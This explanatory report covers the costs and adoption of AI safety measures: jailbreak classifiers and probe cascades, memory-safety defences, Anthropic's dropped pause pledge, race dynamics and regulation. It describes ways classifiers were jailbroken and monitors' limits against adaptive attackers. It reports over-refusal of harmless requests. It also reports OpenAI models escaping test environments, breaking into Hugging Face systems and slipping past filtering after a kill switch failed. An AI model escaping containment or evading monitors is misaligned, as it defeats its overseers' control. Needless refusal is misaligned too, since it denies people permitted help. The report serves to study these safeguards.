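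Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is easy to add to their existing training and causes little loss of ability. Alignment pretraining needs no new algorithm, type of model, or filtering. Google's experience with Gboard supports the argument, since its engineers often kept an older way of adding noise because the more accurate one needed too much memory and planning. But Tice and colleagues' evidence comes from research models, and they recommend the method to developers without showing that any has adopted it. A company that did would still have to decide whether fewer bad choices on a questionnaire justify losing a few points on the tests that its customers compare.

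## How safety classifiers became cheap enough to run on all traffic

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Unlike safety training, it uses computation on every request. It can also refuse harmless requests, and on a popular chatbot even a small error rate affects many people. Anthropic has published measurements of the added computation and the mistaken refusals for successive versions of one system. Its own staff made nearly all of them, but they gave enough detail for outsiders to check the main comparisons.

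### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for protecting models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. They used language models to generate example requests and answers from these rules, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

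The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat it, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

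The researchers then built new classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using many more examples of harmless content and different thresholds for blocking. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 sampled conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also applies to a version that covered only chemical weapons. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the prototype's broader rules.

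The 23.7% estimate uses the prices Anthropic charges customers, which may not match its real costs. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The classifiers had to process nearly all of these tokens again, so the overhead depended mainly on how much cheaper Haiku was per token than the model it guarded. An even smaller classifier would have cost less, but Sharma and colleagues found that larger ones caught more attacks.

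The protection was strong but incomplete. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. Of the 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions, four got past all of them, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computation and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system. They also found that, because one classifier looked only at the request and the other only at the answer, an attacker could exploit the system by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own.

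The solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 attempts against the new one, which is less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, because a model the size of Haiku now had to check the answers too, which a smaller model had done in the older design.

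### A cheap first check

Most requests are obviously harmless, so it is wasteful to have an expensive classifier examine all of them. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes on only the suspicious cases. The average cost per request is

total cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

The first stage never refuses anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the total is

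0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, so escalating fewer requests would save little more. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cascade would still cost at least a third as much as running the second-stage classifier on everything.

The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, partly because a newer model and more efficient software had made the second-stage classifier about three times cheaper. Multiplying the two savings gives nearly seven rather than 5.4, so the rounded figures are only a rough guide.

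### Using activations the model has already computed

To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that cost almost nothing. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability p that an exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The main model computes the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

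A single unusual word could trigger such a simple probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens. On a collection of earlier attacks, the probe was almost as good as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores caught more attacks than using either alone.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. The decision on those cases combines both scores. With a first-stage cost close to zero, the formula gives

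0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This total is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the eightfold reduction the researchers report over the earlier cascade. If the probe had still escalated 10%, the total would have been 0.10, so most of the reduction comes from a first stage that uses almost no compute.

The table gives the paper's figures for each version, with computation relative to the older design of two separate classifiers. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

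| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of production traffic refused | Refusals per 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 73,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 38,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 36,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 50,000 |

Testers found only two, five and one serious weaknesses in the last three systems, respectively. With counts this small, the differences in protection between the systems could easily be due to chance, but the fall in computation is far too large to be explained that way.

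### How much cheaper and less intrusive?

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of any version in the table. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Some of the saving comes from newer models and better software, which would have reduced the computation needed for the older designs too.

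*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says the system adds roughly 1% to computation. That figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, but the researchers tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 is more expensive to run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its costs. The overhead for Sonnet is probably higher, though still far below 23.7%.

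The claim about refusals is weaker. Anthropic says that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a system with wider coverage flagged over a month, including any it was right to flag. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

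Whichever baseline is right, a refusal rate of 0.05% still means 50,000 refusals in every 100 million requests. If 1,000 of those 100 million requests were dangerous and the system caught them all, 98% of its refusals would be of harmless requests.

These mistakes do not affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for harmless questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher may therefore have a harmless question blocked every week, although most people never notice the system.

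### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every request with a comparable language model could double the cost of the service. When setting the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

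The researchers found that probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, where a short harmful passage barely affects the average. Training a more flexible probe on long texts solved this but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead designed a probe that uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. It missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs, without training on long texts.

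On its own, this probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests in the tests, or 700,000 in every 100 million. A second stage can correct many of these. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, by the researchers' weighted measure, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

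OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first flags conversations on sensitive topics, such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines them. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

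The compute estimates in these papers leave out some practical slowdowns. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of them from the company Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion. When the probe shared Beam's four graphics chips and 64 people used the model at once, output fell by 4.8%. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it.

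Running the probe on a separate fifth chip reduced output by only 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. But the extra chip increases the hardware by 25%, so output per chip falls by about 20%. A large service might be able to share one extra chip among many copies of the model, though the experiment did not test this.

The probe's false alarm rate in the experiment also varied with the kind of request. At the less strict of two settings, it flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. Three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested as classifiers flagged fewer harmless requests of both kinds, but would have needed far more computation.

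### Fable 5 and the return of false alarms

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow range of requests about biological weapons. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was more capable and therefore more dangerous, and that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

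The classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions. This is clearly a large increase from the earlier 0.05%, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic made each intervention less disruptive for the user by having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead of refusing. Someone with a harmless biology question would get a somewhat weaker answer and a notice explaining the change.

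Some customers can avoid the classifiers. Anthropic sells Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, to approved security organisations at the same price. It also planned to let selected researchers use Fable 5 without the biology safeguards. These exceptions help the people most likely to set off false alarms, but Anthropic has to vet them first. Another new safeguard requires Anthropic to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. This reduces customers' privacy, which isn't captured by measuring computation or refusal rates.

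Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that critics of the 5% figure should compare it with 100%, because without the classifiers Anthropic would not have released the model to the public and users would have got Opus every time. This is a good argument for launching with cautious classifiers, but it doesn't justify leaving them that way. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

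*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier against a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% while still restricting areas such as virology and toxicology.

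Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

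The models themselves also refuse some requests, independently of the classifiers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very little over-refusal on questions about users' wellbeing, bias and the company's usage policy. Anthropic says Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in its programming tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones.

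### Did lower costs lead to adoption?

Over-refusal had to fall before companies could adopt classifiers, since none could have sold a chatbot that refused 44% of its traffic. The evidence suggests that the computation required did not have to fall first. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on production traffic for all four systems in their table, including the exchange classifier, which used 50% more computation than the design it replaced. Some of these systems may have run only in shadow deployments, where a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything, as the final system did in its month-long trial. But Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had long used classifiers to block some requests about biological weapons.

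Anthropic probably adopted classifiers while they were still expensive, and paying to run them on so much traffic gave it a strong reason to make them cheaper. Deployment also let its researchers measure refusals on real requests. The company may have accepted the early costs because it was concerned about weapons and because policies required safeguards.

The published record suggests that Google DeepMind worked in the opposite order with probes. Kramár and colleagues first developed a cheap method, and their findings then informed its deployment in Gemini. Google may have used more expensive classifiers before that, so the order does not show that it would have left Gemini unguarded without probes.

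Lower computing costs also make it easier to extend classifiers to more subjects. Anthropic extended them with Fable 5, although it gave the model's abilities as the reason. Wider coverage can increase false alarms, because less expensive probes do not make it easier to tell a security researcher from a criminal who asks the same question.

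## When cost decides adoption and when other pressures do

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, sets out a simple way to predict which safety techniques a developer will adopt. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and within that limit it picks the techniques that add the most safety. Cost would explain most adoption if developers always chose this way, but they sometimes leave low-cost measures unused and accept high-cost ones, often because of an accident, a rival or a law.

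### A budget for safety

Suppose a company will give up at most 5% of its product's usefulness and expects 100 serious incidents a year if it does nothing. Suppose also that the benefits of different techniques can be added together. The figures in this table are invented.

| Technique | Usefulness lost | Incidents prevented | Incidents prevented per 1% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 1% | 20 | 20 |
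| Human review of risky actions | 4% | 32 | 8 |
| Delaying release for outside tests | 5% | 35 | 7 |

The filter and human review together cost 5% and prevent 52 incidents. The delay also costs 5% but prevents only 35, so the company doesn't use it. If better research cut the cost of the delay to 4%, the company could combine the delay with the filter and prevent 55 incidents. If someone instead persuaded the company to raise its budget to 10%, it would use all three techniques and prevent 87.

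A company usually can't deploy half a technique, so the technique that offers the best value for money isn't always the best choice. With a budget of 4%, human review alone prevents more incidents than the filter alone, even though the filter is better value.

According to Redwood Research, this model suits a developer that takes the risks seriously but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It can also suit a developer that cares less about safety but will make concessions up to some cost, for example to keep valued employees who threaten to leave. Those employees can ask for the measures they think most effective and are well placed to check whether the company carries them out.

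The model works badly when the company is trying to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the least loss of usefulness. If the public in the example had heard only of outside testing, the company might choose the delay, lose the same 5% of usefulness and prevent 17 fewer incidents. Redwood Research thinks that lost usefulness still helps to predict what a company will do in such cases, but that other factors may matter more, such as how easy a demand is to understand, who supports it and whether outsiders can check compliance.

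A lack of outside pressure also affects whether companies adopt a technique. Garrido and colleagues studied nine companies without differential privacy, and no customer or regulator was asking any of them for a particular ε.

### Defences against memory bugs

Software security is a good test of the model because engineers have measured the cost of many defences against the same problem. Programs in C and C++ often contain bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, or use a block that the program has already released. The attacker can then overwrite data that controls what the program does next. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) compares the defences then available.

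The stack canary is one of the memory-safety defenses with the lowest overhead. It is a secret random number stored next to a return address, which is where the program continues when a function ends. An overflow that runs into the address changes the canary first, and the program stops when it detects the change. AddressSanitizer checks much more, using a map of which memory the program may use as it runs. Complete memory safety also requires tracking which block each pointer (a stored memory address) belongs to and whether that block is still in use.

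| Defence | Average slowdown | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Under 1% | Widely, in finished products |
| AddressSanitizer | 73% | Mainly in testing, to find bugs before release |
| Complete memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | Research |
| Apple's hardware memory tagging | No figure published | Always on in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air |

The first three rows fit the model well. Canaries give weak protection, since an attacker can sometimes learn the secret number or bypass it to change the address, but they add almost no overhead. AddressSanitizer is too slow for most finished products, but the slowdown is acceptable in testing, where only the developer has to wait. Leike made a similar point about AI when he wrote that a tenfold penalty might be tolerable inside a laboratory.

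Memory tagging moves much of the work into the processor. Each block of memory gets a secret tag, and a program can reach the block only through a pointer with the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next crashes the program instead of letting an attacker in. When the program releases a block and reuses the memory, the tag changes and old pointers stop working.

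Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for tagging in 2019. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a five-year effort to build a version that could run all the time, including work with Arm to fix weaknesses in the specification. Apple launched this version in 2025 to protect the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. Apple reports "minimal performance impact" but gives no percentage. To limit the slowdown, the system relies on software to keep different types of data apart and tags only smaller blocks of memory, which the software cannot protect by itself. Google had offered tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to people who joined a programme for users at high risk of attack.

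So users notice little effect, but Apple still spent engineering time, chip area, processor speed and memory on it. Apple did this mainly to stop spyware that targets very few people, so the decision is hard to explain by the direct benefit to a typical customer. But Apple sells the iPhone partly on its security, and it designs both the chip and the operating system. Szekeres and colleagues set aside new hardware as "unrealistic" in 2013, and it still would be for most software companies.

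### Is there a 10% limit?

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defences with more than about 10% overhead tend not to become widespread, and noted that some people in the industry put the limit at 5%. Their own comparison is weak evidence for either number. The four defences in use had average slowdowns that rounded to zero, while the ten not in use had slowdowns from 5% to 116%. No defence fell between zero and 5%, so the data fit a limit of 1% as well as one of 5%. The slowdowns are also rough, because each defence was tested by its own developers, on different computers and sometimes with different programs.

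Besides cost, compatibility problems were an obstacle to adoption, affecting nine of the ten unused defences. Some raised false alarms when a protected program used an older, unprotected library, and others had to analyse a whole program at once, which is difficult when programs share components. Szekeres and colleagues blame such problems for two defences going unused despite overheads they considered low, at around 10% and 16%.

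Evidence that cost affects adoption comes from address randomisation, which moves code to unpredictable places in memory so that attackers cannot find it. On Linux, randomising shared libraries caused almost no slowdown, and distributions did it by default. Randomising the main program as well slowed 32-bit computers by about 10%, and most distributions left it off. The comparison is informative because the technique is the same and the main difference is the slowdown. Several major distributions later turned on full randomisation for 64-bit programs, which it slows much less.

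Partial defences with lower overhead have since become more common. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) describes several that limit what an attacker can do with corrupted memory without preventing the corruption itself. Each has little overhead and is already used at large scale on at least one platform.

The patches for Meltdown are an exception to any rule that developers reject protections that slow software by more than 10%. Meltdown, a flaw made public in January 2018, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on many Intel processors. Microsoft, Apple and the developers of Linux hid most of that memory while ordinary programs were running, which made every switch between a program and the operating system slower. Many people hardly noticed, but some databases ran more than 10% slower in early tests. Even so, the patches were on by default for most affected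 computers.

Meltdown was an emergency, and no fix with a smaller slowdown worked as well. The major operating systems received their patches at about the same time, so customers could not avoid the slowdown by switching. A related flaw, Spectre variant 1, shows that an emergency doesn't always lead companies to accept whatever slowdown a fix requires. Apple writes that general protection against it has a "prohibitive CPU cost", and that no consumer operating system had solved the problem by 2025. For its tagging system, Apple designed a narrower defence that makes the flaw much harder to exploit, with almost no slowdown.

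### Anthropic's promise to pause

Stopping work on a new model can cost an AI company far more than running a slower model, because competitors keep developing theirs. Anthropic accepted that cost in principle in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not provide them in time.

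On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In a separate explanation, Anthropic says it met the old policy's third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs". It credits that policy with prompting it to develop the classifiers that later became much cheaper. But it says one company might be unable to reach higher levels alone. As an example, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

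Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic thought these ambiguous results would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had another problem. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that the commitment was never absolute, because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without equivalent protection.

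Version 3.0 keeps some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
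| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Delay has the smallest downside in the first two situations, because Anthropic either has time to spare or faces competitors that are also being careful. But Anthropic must first have clear or strong evidence about its competitors' models, and it acknowledges that it often won't.

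Many critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held accountable for doing so. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to bear costs for safety, but he approves of Anthropic admitting it in advance.

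Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will use this change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Version 3.0 left existing safeguards in place and added regular public reports on risk.

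### When a larger risk does not slow a race

Anthropic's argument resembles a result in game theory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In this model, making the potential disaster bigger does not make the competitors more careful.

As a simplified example, suppose that the first of two companies to deploy gains 100 and the other gains 20. Once either company deploys, both face an expected loss of 500 from a possible disaster. The first company ends up with 100 − 500 = −400 and the other with 20 − 500 = −480. Each company is 80 better off being first, whether the expected loss is 5 or 5,000. If neither deployed, each would get zero, which is better for both, but neither company can ensure that alone.

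Tan considers two remedies. If the company that deploys had to pay an extra 90 in liability, being first would be worth −490 and waiting would be better. If the companies agreed to share the gains equally, neither would have a reason to hurry. Tan acknowledges that nobody may be able to collect the liability payment after a large enough disaster.

The result assumes that one company's restraint does not make the disaster less likely. If waiting reduced the expected loss from 500 to 400, the company that waited would end up with 20 − 400 = −380, which is better than −400. A pause could reduce the expected loss if it persuaded others to be careful, or if the company used the time to solve a safety problem for everyone. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is about how likely these effects are. Anthropic's version 3.0 assumes that a lone pause could make the world less safe, while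 Williams and Freund think it might have prompted others to act.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. That may describe a future race for AI that surpasses people at every task, but several companies now earn money from competing models. In this kind of market, a company loses less by coming second, so it has more room to be cautious. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the companies choose it before the race begins and the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first.

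### Pauses after accidents

Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race to build such AI. In 2026, however, accidents led companies to pause some training, at least briefly. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

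OpenAI's monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, twice the limit that Szekeres and colleagues suggested for software. But OpenAI uses it only for its riskiest work. If that work made up a tenth of the company's computing, the total overhead would be about 2%. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new rules, staff must pause the training run or test unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

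Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had also paused some of its training. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, so that promise cannot explain the pause.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

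Eleven days is about 3% of a year, but the pause also led to lasting work and restrictions. OpenAI rebuilt the training environment so that frontier models no longer have live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, which revealed further ways to reach the internet and escape from isolated computers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI wrote during the pause, says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

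OpenAI accepted these costs without knowing that its competitors would do the same. This is evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop for a risk that had not yet caused an incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so continuing had become more expensive too. The pause was also short, and OpenAI resumed training once it had fixed the problem.

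### Amodei's proposal

A law could make every competitor bear the same costs. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to call for mandatory tests of the most capable models. At the same time, Anthropic published a legislative framework that would let the government block or delay dangerous releases.

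Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposes that US law require frontier developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

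If each model speeds up work on its successor, a developer might build several generations before anyone has properly examined the first. The waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could influence the design of the next.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit. An established company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Anthropic already does some of what the plan would require, so it would have less to change than a competitor that does not.

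The June framework would exempt most small companies. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. But a company just above those limits could be at a disadvantage to larger ones. If the required assessments cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, compared with 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

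The waiting period, by contrast, would most hold back the companies with the strongest models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support suggests that the idea doesn't benefit Anthropic alone, but they all lead large AI developers and might welcome rules that made it harder for newcomers to catch up. Self-interest would be a good reason to examine the plan's details, but it would not show that the rules were harmful.

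### What a rule for everyone changes

Leike worried that customers would leave a company whose safer model was 10% less capable. If the law imposed the same loss of capability on every model, customers would have no better model to switch to. The companies would still lose some revenue, but none would fall behind a less careful rival. A compulsory 90-day delay would also leave the competitors' ranking roughly the same.

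A rule that requires every developer to use a safeguard removes only the competitive disadvantage of using it. Users would still wait longer for better models, and filters would still refuse some of a chemistry teacher's harmless questions. If the safeguard does little good, requiring everyone to use it creates more waste.

The rule also has to apply to every serious competitor. A US law would not directly bind a Chinese developer that sells or gives away its models elsewhere. If such a developer were three months behind, a US company could lose most of its lead during a 90-day wait. International agreements could reduce this problem, but governments would need a way to check that others were complying.

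Domestic enforcement can also fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay releases without necessarily finding the models' dangers.

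Lawmakers also have to choose which safeguards to require. Redwood Research notes that they must choose in advance, favour measures that outsiders can verify and expect companies to lobby for changes. A limit on total risk would avoid some of these problems by letting each company find the cheapest way to comply. But risk is difficult to measure, as Anthropic found with biological risk, and companies would have a reason to underestimate it.

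Existing laws mostly require less expensive measures. Anthropic lists laws in California, New York and the European Union that make frontier developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan costs far less than stopping a training run, and the company decides most of what the plan contains. OpenAI has written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, and keeps a separate voluntary policy that can go further.

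Laws can also require companies to disclose accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI told European regulators about the break-in at Hugging Face, and cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Disclosure can create public pressure that makes a company pay for stronger safeguards, though it does not make a model safer by itself.

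A government can just as easily take a safeguard away, as the US did when Order 216-26 banned noise from census statistics.
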